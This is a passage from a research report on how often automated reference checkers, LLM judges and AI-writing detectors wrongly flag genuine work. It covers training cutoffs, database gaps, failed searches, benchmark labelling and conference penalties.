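The share of genuine papers that GPT-5.1 flagged rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. It flagged 56.2% of those from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025 (138 of 139), which fits its training cutoff of September 2024. It also caught more of the recent fakes (95.8%, up from 83.7%), because it flagged most papers, genuine or fake.

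A later training cutoff lowers the false-positive rate, but it explains only part of the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4's training data runs 11 months later, and its false-positive rate is 28 points lower on 2024 papers and 42 points lower on 2025 papers. However, its rate is also 18 points lower on papers from 2021–2023, which both models had the chance to learn, so part of the gap has another cause. GPT-5.4 still flagged 28.0% of the 2024 papers, although all of them came out before its cutoff, so a model can evidently fail to recognise a paper that is old enough to be in its training data.

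The two Gemini models also show that the cutoff doesn't fully explain the false positives. They have the same cutoff, but Flash flagged 59.5% of the recent papers and Pro flagged 25.0%. Pro may have memorized more papers or may be less likely to reject an unfamiliar one, and the false-positive rates alone can't separate these explanations.

The results for the two Claude models, whose rates held steady, are ambiguous in the same way. The recent papers also come from DBLP, so the models may have accepted them from memory rather than judged unfamiliar references more carefully. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They gave models only the title and year of 150 genuine recent papers and asked for the authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if the surnames in the answer overlapped enough with the true list.

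| Model | Papers recalled | Papers flagged | Accepted, of those recalled | Accepted, of those not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 92% | – | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 24% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 13% | 91% | 84% |

Opus accepted most of the papers whose authors it couldn't name, so reciting records from memory doesn't explain its low rate. But recognition is easier than recall, and a model that can't name a paper's authors may still recognise their names when it sees them. The probe therefore gives only a lower bound on what the models have memorised, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

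Sonnet's steadiness is also less certain than the 12.0% suggests, because it was measured in early May 2026, before the model's behaviour changed. Later that month, Sonnet flagged 24% of recent papers in the recall test and 29% in another test, compared with about 16% of genuine references in the main set. Opus showed no such gap.

The 2026 biomedical papers are a better test of memory because they came out after every model's cutoff. Both Claude models flagged about 95% of them but only 10% to 13% of biomedical papers from 2021–2023, so the difference was due to the papers' age rather than their field. Across all the models, the date was the stated reason for 89% of the wrong flags on the 2026 papers (for example, that 2026 is in the future), compared with 2% of those on the older biomedical papers.

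The models rejected these papers on their dates alone, which is a different mistake from failing to recognise a title. The prompt includes a check on whether the year makes sense and lists a future date as a fault, but it doesn't give the current date. A model that relies on its training data will then treat any paper from this year as impossible. The test therefore can't settle the question of memorisation. A cleaner test would use papers from after the training cutoff and give the model the current date.

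The same mistake may account for many of the wrong flags in the main comparison. The main set includes 22 genuine preprints from February 2026, added to test how judges handle recent work. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged about 25 references in this set. If it rejected all 22 preprints, as it rejected every biomedical paper from 2026, its false-positive rate on the older papers would be under 1%.

### Reminding the model of its cutoff

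Kim and colleagues next added a note to the prompt, in which they told the model that its training data has a cutoff and that it should answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer or if it could not confidently recall the paper. They did not give the model the cutoff date or the current date.

| Model | Recent genuine papers flagged, standard prompt | The same, with the note | "Uncertain" on recent references, with the note | "Uncertain" on older references, with the note |
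|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

The two zeros overstate the models' success because the rates leave out "uncertain" verdicts. Qwen3-235B gave a definite verdict on only one of the 448 recent references, and GPT-5.1 on about 25. Both also became uncertain about many older papers they had previously judged. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts changed little. Sonnet came closest to following the note. It still judged more than nine in ten of the older references, but left almost half of the recent ones for a person to check.

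Tests on news claims suggest why a reminder might be needed. *CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for fact-checking Chinese misinformation, found that models acknowledged their knowledge cutoff less than 30% of the time on average. It also describes models that rely more on information seen often in training than on dates the user supplies.

Retrieved evidence might solve the problem. In *CAAFC* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B received evidence from a search and checked 196 claims published on or after the model's release date. It did about as well as on older claims, which suggests that it was relying on the evidence. But only 14 of the 196 claims were true, so the test is weak evidence about how often the model wrongly flags true claims.

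### Treating a missing record as proof

A judge may also wrongly flag genuine items because of how it interprets a missing record. Kim and colleagues isolated this possible cause in an experiment without a language model. They searched CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv for each of the 1,119 references in the main set. They counted a reference as confirmed by a database if the search there returned a record whose title was at least 85% similar. They then applied three rules to the same search results.

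| Rule | Genuine references flagged | Fakes flagged | $d/f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the paper | 72.9% | 83.5% | 1.1 |
| Flag if at least two lack it | 20.1% | 41.7% | 2.1 |
| Flag if all three lack it | 4.9% | 25.1% | 5.1 |

Nothing changes between the rows except the rule, so the rule alone can raise the false-positive rate fifteenfold. Subtracting one row from the next shows how many databases confirmed each kind of reference:

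| Databases that confirm the title | Share of genuine references | Share of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 25.1% |
| One | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Two | 52.8% | 41.8% |
| All three | 27.1% | 16.5% |

More than half of the genuine references are missing from exactly one of the three databases, so this is normal for a real paper. Even absence from two is almost no evidence of a fake, since 15.2% of genuine references and 16.6% of fakes are missing from two. Absence from all three is about five times as common among fakes as among genuine references.

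Real papers are missing from some databases because each database covers a different part of the literature. CrossRef covers works with registered DOIs, and the DBLP records for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers have none. arXiv has only what authors upload to it. CrossRef and OpenAlex can also take weeks or months to add a new preprint. The strictest rule therefore flags a conference paper that is on arXiv and in OpenAlex but not in CrossRef, as well as a journal article that is in CrossRef and OpenAlex but was never posted as a preprint on arXiv.

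Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack the paper misses three quarters of the fakes, because most fakes in this benchmark are real papers with altered details. A title search still finds a real paper listed with the wrong authors. If the fakes were references that a chatbot had invented outright, the rule would miss a smaller share of them, and absence from one or two databases would be stronger evidence that a reference is fake.

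The experiment shows what happens if a judge follows the strictest rule, but it does not show that language models follow that rule. Models with search tools have high false-positive rates, and Kim and colleagues infer from this that language models tend to follow it.

### Searches that fail

A database search can also fail because too many requests have arrived, the access key has expired, or the database takes too long to respond. If the program then passes on an empty list of results, the judge can't distinguish the failure from a search that worked and found nothing, so it treats the paper as missing and flags it.

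When Semantic Scholar limits the number of requests, the checker that Neralla and colleagues describe sometimes receives no candidate papers and scores the reference zero, which it labels "likely hallucinated". The same reference may pass an hour later. Kim and colleagues had to leave Semantic Scholar out of their three-database experiment because it rejected their key on every request.

Failed searches can be very common. In one set-up that Kim and colleagues examined, 53.7% of references had at least one search that never finished. After they added access keys and slowed the requests down, the share fell to 10.0%. The run also got faster, because the program no longer spent its time repeating failed requests. In a separate test on 119 references, with the same model and prompt, a check cleared 24% of flags when arXiv was responding and 12% when it mostly wasn't. Kim and colleagues did not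 control for failed searches in their main results, so the rates for tools that use databases partly depend on how well those databases were working that day.

Even a simple DOI check can fail for a paper that exists. A publisher's website may block automated requests, which a poorly written program may report as a dead link. An arXiv DOI that ends in a version number, such as "v1", doesn't work because only the form without it is registered. In both cases, anyone can find the paper by its title.

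### The same models with search tools

Kim and colleagues compared the same models with and without tools for looking papers up, which one would expect to reduce wrong flags. In one version with tools, the model could search the databases directly. In the other, it could call bibtex-updater, which searches them and reports what it finds. The table gives the share of genuine references flagged.

| Model and references | No tools | Database searches | bibtex-updater |
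|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, main set | 12.7% | – | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1, main set | 41.1% | 47.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.1, held-out set | 48.1% | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's citations | 28.5% | – | 4.5% |

Sonnet's false-positive rate rose the most, more than tripling. Both of Sonnet's figures come from early May, before the model's behaviour changed. The tool also raised its detection rate from 78.1% to 99.0%. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate was already high and rose by only 6 or 7 points on the main set. On the held-out set, database searches raised that rate, but bibtex-updater lowered it.

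Kim and colleagues attribute the increases to models flagging a reference as soon as one search finds no match. The instructions for models using bibtex-updater somewhat encourage this by stating that results such as "not found" or "venue mismatch" suggest a hallucination.

But missing records can't explain the whole increase with bibtex-updater. The program flags 5.1% of the genuine references in the main set. A model that accepted those flags and also treated every undecided result as proof of fabrication would flag 14.0%, far below 43% or 47%. Either the models also flagged papers that the program had verified, or the program returned worse results in those runs, perhaps because searches failed.

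On the citations that ChatGPT had written for literature reviews, bibtex-updater instead reduced false flags. With it, GPT-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the genuine citations, down from 28.5%, and caught 97.5% of the faulty ones, up from 84.6%. The model answered "uncertain" for 22 of the 341 references. Kim and colleagues point out that the genuine references in this set are journal articles with good database records, so the program can usually verify them fully. The machine-learning papers in the main set more often produce a partial match, which the model then has to interpret. This run also used authenticated access to two of the databases, which may have contributed by reducing failed searches.

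In another version, the model didn't choose whether to use the tool. Software ran bibtex-updater on every reference and put the results in GPT-5.1's prompt. The false-positive rate fell from 41.1% to 14.4% on the main set and from 48.1% to 25.6% on the held-out set. But GPT-5.1 gained hardly any of the program's ability to spot wrong authors. bibtex-updater alone caught 98.5% of references with swapped authors, while GPT-5.1 caught only 47.8% after reading its results, because it often dismissed real mismatches as database errors. So database evidence doesn't necessarily make a model more suspicious, and its effect depends heavily on how the model obtains and weighs it.

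### Misread and incomplete references

Some wrong flags start before the reference reaches a judge. Badalova and Mayr named errors in reading PDFs as one cause but did not isolate their effect. That would require running the same tools on correctly typed copies of the same references.

In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, removing entries that were unlikely to be academic works lowered the share of unmatched entries from 4.9% to 2.33%, and re-extracting the titles more carefully lowered it to 1.54%. So about half of the failures came from sources that a scholarly database wouldn't normally list, and about a sixth came from misread titles. A tool that flagged every entry left unmatched after the first pass would have flagged all of these.

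A misread field can lower a genuine reference's score more than a missing one. Suppose the tool that Neralla and colleagues tested finds a paper by its exact title, but the model reading the reference has put the wrong text in the author and journal fields. Both fields then score zero, the total is 0.60 × 100 = 60, and the tool reports a "partial" match, which counts as a flag. If the model had found no authors or journal, the title score would have replaced both, giving a total of 100 and a verdict of "verified". The model's output also varies slightly between runs, so the same reference can pass one time and fail the next.

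Kim and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by removing one field at a time from 150 references. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the references as complete lists of fields, it flagged 14.5% of the genuine ones. It flagged 50.0% without the title, 33.3% without the authors, and 27.5% without the year. Removing the venue or the DOI did not increase its wrong flags. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 81.2% with all fields present and 94.0% without the title.

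Removing the DOI changed the false-positive rate of these two models by no more than 3 points. This is a little surprising, because Kim and colleagues warn that a missing DOI raises the rate for judges that consider it suspicious. However, only 71 of the 150 references had a DOI to remove, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

Software can also flag correct references when they follow a style it wasn't designed for. bibtex-updater recognizes alternative names for 17 major machine-learning conferences, but it wrongly flagged many references with standard journal abbreviations such as "Proc. Natl. Acad. Sci. U.S.A." On a set that included biomedical papers from 2026, it flagged 37.5% of the genuine references. Common reasons were initials in place of authors' full first names and different years for a paper's online and print versions.

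Kim and colleagues then built a cleaner set of biomedical papers from 2021–2023, taking every field from CrossRef's own record. The false-positive rate was 11.2%, but the program left 71% of the genuine references undecided, which count as passes. Clean records therefore prevented most wrong flags but did not enable the program to confirm that most of the references were real.

### Suggestive questions and training

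Two further explanations are plausible but have much weaker support. One is that a question can presuppose a fault. The code experiment described earlier suggests this, since GPT-4o rejected many more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. For references, the closest evidence comes from the prompt without the list of faults, but that prompt also changed what counted as a fault. A direct test would compare "Is this reference genuine?" with "What is wrong with this reference?" while defining a fault the same way in both prompts. Kim and colleagues tested four prompts but did not make this comparison.

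The other explanation is that training rewards models for finding faults. A model that is rewarded for each real error it reports, and penalized little for a false alarm, would learn to report too many errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that some models cope better with recent papers because they were trained to admit uncertainty. But they compared finished products, which also differ in size and training data, and did not train any models themselves. Testing the idea properly would mean training two copies of one model with different penalties for false alarms, then giving both the same genuine references.

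Training can't have made language models suspicious of everything, because the judges described earlier accepted about half of the wrong mathematical answers. It could still have made particular models suspicious, or made models suspicious on particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose between May and September 2026, which could be due to training or to the service that relayed the requests.

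## Counting wrong flags by category of item and error

A false-positive rate depends on which references count as genuine. Suppose an author cites "Attention Is All You Need", a real machine-learning paper from 2017, with the right authors and year, but gives the conference as ICML instead of NeurIPS. Readers could still find the paper in seconds. A tool that flags the reference catches a real mistake, but it also groups a real paper with invented ones.

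The benchmark by Kim and colleagues counts this reference as a fake, along with three other kinds of reference to works that exist: a preprint cited as if a conference had published it, a reference with names missing from the middle of its author list, and a preprint cited with the wrong venue and year. These four types make up 139 of the 519 fakes in the held-out set. To see how much they matter, the researchers used that set to score 20 checkers in three ways, though some of the 20 are variants of the same tool.

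### One reference scored three ways

Under the original scoring, flagging the 2017 paper is correct and passing it is a miss. The second scoring leaves out the four types, so neither verdict counts. The third treats those types as genuine, so flagging the paper is a false accusation and passing it is correct. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for six of the checkers. The cascade in the first row combines bibtex-updater with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

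| Checker | Share of the four types flagged | Counted as fabrications | Left out | Counted as false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 99.3% | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| bibtex-updater | 59.7% | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.1% | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.2% | 0.427 | 0.517 | 0.459 |
| DOI check only | 6.5% | 0.211 | 0.273 | 0.274 |

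The cascade leads in the first two columns, and bibtex-updater leads in the third. Compared with the original scoring, 12 of the 20 checkers change rank when the four types are left out, and 16 change rank when flags on them count as false accusations.

The published rates for the held-out set imply the following numbers of flags, which reproduce all six coefficients for the two leading tools:

| References | Flagged by the cascade | Flagged by bibtex-updater |
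|---|---|---|
| 312 with nothing wrong | 18 | 25 |
| 139 to real works with wrong details | 138 | 83 |
| 380 other fakes | 376 | 352 |

Counting the 139 references as genuine raises the cascade's false-positive rate from 5.8% (18 of 312) to 34.6% (156 of 451) and bibtex-updater's from 8.0% to 23.9%. Neither tool's verdicts change between the scorings.

The third column is a slightly unfair test of the language models. Their standard prompt lists all 14 types of fault, including these four, so a model that flags the 2017 paper is following the prompt. A conference that wanted to catch only invented works would write a different prompt. The third column therefore shows what happens when someone uses a strict checker for a narrower purpose, and is weaker evidence of what the models could do with better instructions.

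The first column may be too generous, because the way the researchers made some of these faults makes them easy to spot. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier that looked nothing up and used only surface features, such as the number of authors and the length of the title. It caught 38.8% of the four types in the held-out set, with a false-positive rate of 9.6%.

### Who would call it a hallucination?

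Conferences don't agree on which errors make a reference hallucinated. According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's 2026 instructions count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. They explicitly exclude a wrong but real venue, a swapped author list and a few missing authors. ICLR's definition also covers "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", without setting a clear limit. ACL made hallucinated references grounds for rejection but did not define them.

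ICML's rule is more lenient than even the third scoring, which still counts a real paper cited with another paper's authors as a fake. Since bibtex-updater flags nearly all swapped author lists, it would make many more false accusations under ICML's rule than the third column shows.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a reference fake. Shi and colleagues call a reference fake if its title, authors, identifier, venue or year conflicts with the record, though they allow for differences between a preprint and its published version. They would label the 2017 paper fake. Zhao and colleagues would not, because they count only titles that don't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education, would not either, because it requires both a failed search by hand and at least one verifiably fabricated detail. It also accepts references with missing authors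 or venues if the rest is correct and the work can be found.

Instead of using only two labels, GPTZero has a class called "exist with minor issues" for references whose title and authors match a real work but whose other details, such as the year, do not all match. When the company ran its checker on 419 references from published papers, it called 2 fake (0.5%) and found only a partial match for another 26. If those 26 also count as flags, the rate rises to 6.7%. The company suggests that some of them contain real mistakes by the citing authors, but it doesn't say how many.

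Wrong details in a reference can come from scholarly databases, not just from a language model or a careless author. Sakai and colleagues found a Semantic Scholar record that cuts off a paper's title after "large language models for natural", and a Google Scholar record for a paper that doesn't seem to exist. An author who copied either record in good faith would have a faulty reference, and a strict checker would correctly flag it. But the flag would be poor evidence that the author had used a chatbot, let alone done anything dishonest.

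### When the labels are wrong

Even with an agreed definition, a benchmark can put a reference on the wrong side. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of the 27 references that the recheck described earlier moved from "fake" to "genuine", and Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged 8. Assuming that those verdicts come from the September run, we can work out roughly how the two models would have scored under the old labels:

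| | Genuine references flagged, old labels | Genuine references flagged, corrected | Fakes flagged, old labels | Fakes flagged, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.0% | 16.1% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.4% | 88.0% | 90.6% |

Under the old labels, Sonnet looks better on both measures. Under the corrected labels, Opus has the lower false-positive rate, and Sonnet's lead in detection shrinks from 2.7 points to 1. The old labels favoured the more suspicious model, because flagging a genuine reference mislabelled as fake counted as a catch and passing it counted as a miss. Only about 4% of the supposed fakes were mislabelled, but that was enough to change which of these two similar models had the lower false-positive rate.

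Asking other language models to check the labels would not have fixed this. Kim and colleagues gave three of them the 52 relabelled references from the main and held-out sets, mixed with 80 fakes from real incidents. The majority vote was right about 97.5% of the fakes but only 32.7% of the real papers. bibtex-updater, which searches databases, had passed 40 of the 52 while they were still labelled fake.

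The opposite error, a faulty reference labelled as genuine, makes a judge look worse than it is. If 2 in every 1,000 references labelled genuine are faulty, a judge that catches 90% of the faulty ones and never flags a genuine one will have a measured false-positive rate of 0.18%. That is above the 0.13% needed to spare 95% of honest papers from a wrong flag, so testing a judge against that standard requires nearly perfect labels as well as thousands of references.

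### Which genuine references get flagged

The false-positive rate also varies widely between kinds of genuine reference. Kim and colleagues averaged the rates of 18 checkers for each of the five conferences in their benchmark. The table lists these averages with the other rates researchers have measured by category.

| Kind of genuine reference | Checker | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ICML papers | average of 18 | 44% |
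| ICLR papers | average of 18 | 36% |
| NeurIPS papers | average of 18 | 32% |
| AAAI papers | average of 18 | 13% |
| CVPR papers | average of 18 | 9% |
| Preprints from February 2026 | 15 of the 18 | 100% |
| Journal articles, natural sciences | bibtex-updater | 12.3% |
| Journal articles, social sciences | bibtex-updater | 5.6% |
| Journal articles, humanities | bibtex-updater | 0% |
| Court citations missing from a free database | GPT-5 | 24.0% |
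| Books, theses, reports and websites | – | not measured |
| Non-English works and translated titles | – | not measured |

All five conferences are prestigious, so the gap between 44% and 9% has little to do with quality. In this benchmark, every genuine paper from AAAI and CVPR has a DOI, and none from the other three does. That could explain why tools that search CrossRef treat the two groups differently, but it is a less obvious explanation for models without search tools. In the experiment described earlier, removing the DOI from references barely changed the two models' rates, so the papers may also differ in some other way that affects the rates.

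The size of the gap between conferences depends on the checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of wrong flags varies by 1.3 percentage points across the five conferences, and bibtex-updater's by 6.3. GPT-5.1's varies by 69.5 points, and one model with search tools varies by 93.9. With that last model, an author's chance of a wrong flag depends almost entirely on which conference published the cited paper.

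The figures by academic field are much weaker because they divide up only the 172 genuine articles that ChatGPT had cited. The 0% for the humanities is especially easy to misread, since humanities scholars rely heavily on books, which that set leaves out. Kim and colleagues say their conclusions don't extend to monographs, archival sources or non-English citation practices.

An online search can't fairly judge some kinds of source. GPTZero has an "unknown" class for private letters, unpublished lecture notes and archival material that isn't online. This seems right, but it only works if the reference makes clear what kind of source it is. A reference to a real but old technical report may look just like a reference to an invented one.

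A model can also fail on a topic without flagging anything. Both Claude models returned no verdict on the same 5 of 152 genuine biomedical papers, on subjects such as resistance to coronavirus drugs and HIV antibodies. Kim and colleagues traced this to the provider's content filter. The empty answers count as passes, so they don't raise the false-positive rate, but someone would still have to check those references by hand.

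Nobody seems to have measured how much more often checkers flag a translated title or a Chinese journal article. A good, simple test would be to give a checker two references to each of a set of works, one with the original title and one with the official English title. Since both references are to the same work, any difference in how often it flags them would come from the language.

### AI-writing detectors and non-native writers

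Researchers have measured wrong flags by group of people for another kind of tool, software that judges whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Some of these detectors are classifiers trained on examples of both kinds of writing. Others calculate perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and treat predictable writing as a sign of a machine. Most detectors don't work by asking a chatbot for a verdict.

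In the best-known study, from 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays Chinese students wrote for TOEFL, an English test, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), also reports that the detectors flagged far fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs, so word choice was at least part of the cause.

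In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Even the best detector in 2023 had flagged 48% of the TOEFL essays, so this is a large improvement, but still an alarming rate for an accusation of cheating. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so the usual explanation for the bias doesn't seem to apply to it.

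The same researchers found no consistent bias in Czech. Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native writers and 1% of essays by native schoolchildren. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of 29 non-native essays and one of 29 native essays. Non-native Czech was less predictable to a language model than native Czech, probably because Czech grammar gives learners more chances to make mistakes. The 2023 result may therefore be partly specific to English.

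A basic weakness of comparing groups of writers is that the groups also write different things. A Chinese student taking a timed exam and an American thirteen-year-old differ in much more than their native language. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) suggests that a formal style and a rigid template may account for part of the gap. It also cites a 2026 study of sixteen detectors in which essays by English learners were more often labeled machine-written, so the direction of the English result has held up.

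Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing each text with an edited version of itself. They ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers and on a professionally corrected version of each. On the original manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. Six detectors flagged more than 88% of these manuscripts, so their flags provide almost no information about any of the writers.

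After editing, the share of texts flagged fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with one detector, MAGE, but rose from 19.9% to 27.3% with another, LastDE+. A writer who pays for editing to avoid suspicion may therefore increase the chance of being flagged, depending on the detector. The study included no native writers, so it doesn't measure the gap between native and non-native writers. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts.

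Leading commercial detectors now do much better on some kinds of writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two of them on pre-ChatGPT applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so the rates per essay are lower. These figures count only "AI" verdicts (high-confidence ones, in GPTZero's case), and including "mixed" verdicts raises them considerably.

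This result also limits how large the bias could be. About half of the applicants in the full dataset had studied outside the United States. If that was also true before ChatGPT, GPTZero's wrong-flag rate for this group was at most about 1.6%, even if every wrong flag was on an application from the group. But applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than most learners, so the limit may not hold for a first-year language class.

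The companies' own figures are lower still. Pangram reports that it wrongly flags 0.032% of non-native English texts and 0.01% of texts overall, and says the first rate is not significantly higher. It also reports that Turnitin, a competitor, wrongly flags 1.4% of texts by non-native writers and 1.3% by native writers when the texts are at least 300 words long. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, a review by the British think tank HEPI, mentions a study with no wrong flags on 160 genuine student assignments, though with so few assignments the true rate could still be almost 2%. HEPI concludes that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors, and that they do worst on writing by non-native English writers.

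Other groups have had less attention. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from similar general forums. When the researchers cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant but small, and the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic. Some of the posts could be machine-written, since the collection runs to 2024. *BAID* (2025) provides test sets for a wider range of groups, including speakers of African American and Singaporean English, students with disabilities and writers of different ages.

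### The same overall rate, four times the harm

The following figures are invented, because reference checkers have no comparable measurements for many of the works they are likely to flag. Two tools check the same 1,000 genuine references, and each wrongly flags 50 of them. The harm from a wrong flag is the time an author needs to prove that the work exists, as in the category-weighted formula given earlier.

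| Kind of genuine reference | Number | Time to clear one flag | Flagged by Tool A | Flagged by Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles with DOIs | 600 | 5 minutes | 5% (30) | 1% (6) |
| Conference papers without DOIs | 300 | 10 minutes | 5% (15) | 2% (6) |
| Papers from the past year | 60 | 15 minutes | 5% (3) | 20% (12) |
| Books, reports and translated titles | 40 | 60 minutes | 5% (2) | 65% (26) |
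| All | 1,000 | | 5% (50) | 5% (50) |
| Authors' time | | | 7.75 hours | 30.5 hours |

Tool B takes up about four times as much of authors' time, and 26 of its 50 wrong flags are on 40 references. An author who cites mostly recent journal articles might never notice a problem, while a historian could have most of a bibliography flagged.

A benchmark with only the first two kinds of reference would hide all of this. Tool A's false-positive rate on it would be 5% and Tool B's would be 1.3%, so a conference that relied on the benchmark would choose Tool B.

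## Screening in use and the people it wrongly flagged

Several large conferences began running automated reference checks in 2026. Unlike researchers using a benchmark, the conferences do not know which references are genuine, and their mistakes affect real authors. Those that have described their procedures have people confirm each flag before rejecting a paper, but they have published almost nothing about how many flags were wrong.

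### Reference checks at conferences

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference. Its software extracted the references and looked for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviews of a group of papers, checked the flagged references, and the program chairs, who run the conference, checked them all again. According to ICLR, at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. If they confirmed a hallucinated reference, the chairs "desk-rejected" the paper, meaning they rejected it for breaking the rules, whatever its scientific merit. The authors could appeal.

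ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions (4.0%) for violations of all kinds. It doesn't say how many of these rejections were over references, how many papers the software flagged, or how many authors appealed successfully.

GPTZero (2026) reports running its own checker on 300 papers submitted to ICLR. The tool flagged 90 of them for at least one citation that seemed not to exist online, and people confirmed a hallucinated citation in 50. They cleared the other 40, or 44% of the flagged papers. As a rough estimate, if 40 in every 300 ICLR submissions had been wrongly flagged, someone would have had to clear about 2,600 papers. If reviewers had mistakenly upheld one in a hundred of those flags, 26 papers would have been rejected over references that exist.

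The same sample suggests that about 3,250 ICLR submissions contained a hallucinated citation, more than four times the number that ICLR desk-rejected for any reason. The sample may not be typical, some authors may have withdrawn their papers first (5,042 submissions were withdrawn in all), and GPTZero may have used a broader definition. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* (Esau, Shmatko and colleagues) lists one confirmed example from each of the 50 papers. At least ten of these are real works with wrong authors, including "Segment everything everywhere all at once", which was cited with an entirely wrong author list. ICLR's definition could cover that reference, but ICML's would not.

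GPTZero counts such references because, it argues, no person would reasonably add five nonexistent authors to a real paper (Fortune, 2026). This argument is persuasive for an invented author list but weaker for another of the 50 examples, a reference to the software MLflow that has the right authors and conference but a somewhat different title and the wrong year.

ACL checked much later in the process, running its software on the final versions of papers it had already accepted. Senior members of the program committee reviewed every flag. The chairs then rejected over 100 papers, acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL later said its executive had decided the affected papers "must go through the normal resubmission process". Authors can therefore correct a paper and resubmit it, but the rejection stands. The statement doesn't mention appeals.

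ACL also treats an invented reference as a violation whether a person or a language model wrote it. Its reviewers therefore only need to establish that the work doesn't exist, not how the reference came about.

Two related conferences have since adopted such checks. GPTZero says that EMNLP ran its checker on every bibliography entry in 2026, and EACL has adopted the same procedure for 2027. Senior committee members at both conferences review the flags. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells writing software, reports that EMNLP rejected 258 papers over their references.

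Read strictly, EACL's rule could lead to a paper being rejected for citing a genuine but obscure work. The rule allows rejection for "any unverifiable reference", and EACL describes the tool as detecting references that don't exist in academic databases. A real archival report may not be in any academic database, and a reviewer who also fails to find it hasn't shown that the authors invented it.

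### Penalties and appeals

arXiv has a heavier penalty. Since May 2026, authors who submit a paper with unchecked output from a language model have risked a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) quotes its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as requiring "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". After the year is up, arXiv may still ask an author to submit only work that has passed peer review, typically until three such papers are in.

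Sigurðsson's examples of evidence differ in strength. One is a stray remark from the model, such as a note telling the author to insert the actual results. Anyone can see such a remark, and a gap in a database can't produce one. Another is a citation to a nonexistent paper, which is incontrovertible only if the search for the paper was thorough.

arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, but a person has to make the case. According to heise online, a moderator must document the violation, arXiv must confirm it internally, and the author can appeal. Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports.

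Both arXiv and EACL can penalise every author of a paper. If a wrong flag on a six-author paper survives review, it could keep all six people from submitting, including some who never saw the reference. arXiv makes exceptions for people listed without their consent and for collaborations with thousands of members.

NeurIPS holds authors responsible for all their references. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) calls hallucinated citations a violation of its Code of Conduct and reserves the right to investigate violations even after publication.

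The table compares the published procedures.

| Venue | Who confirms a flag | Possible penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Area chairs, then program chairs | Rejection | Yes |
| ACL 2026 | Program chairs and senior area chairs | Rejection after acceptance | None mentioned |
| EACL 2027 | Senior program committee | Rejection, and all authors ineligible for two conferences | None mentioned |
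| arXiv | A moderator, then internal confirmation | One-year suspension | Yes |

For its 2026 conference, ICML required some authors to review other people's submissions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 398 of these reviewers broke the conference's rules on using language models, and that ICML rejected 497 papers as a result. A wrong flag on a review could therefore have led ICML to reject the reviewer's own paper, which would also have penalized any co-authors.

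### When a detector's score is the evidence

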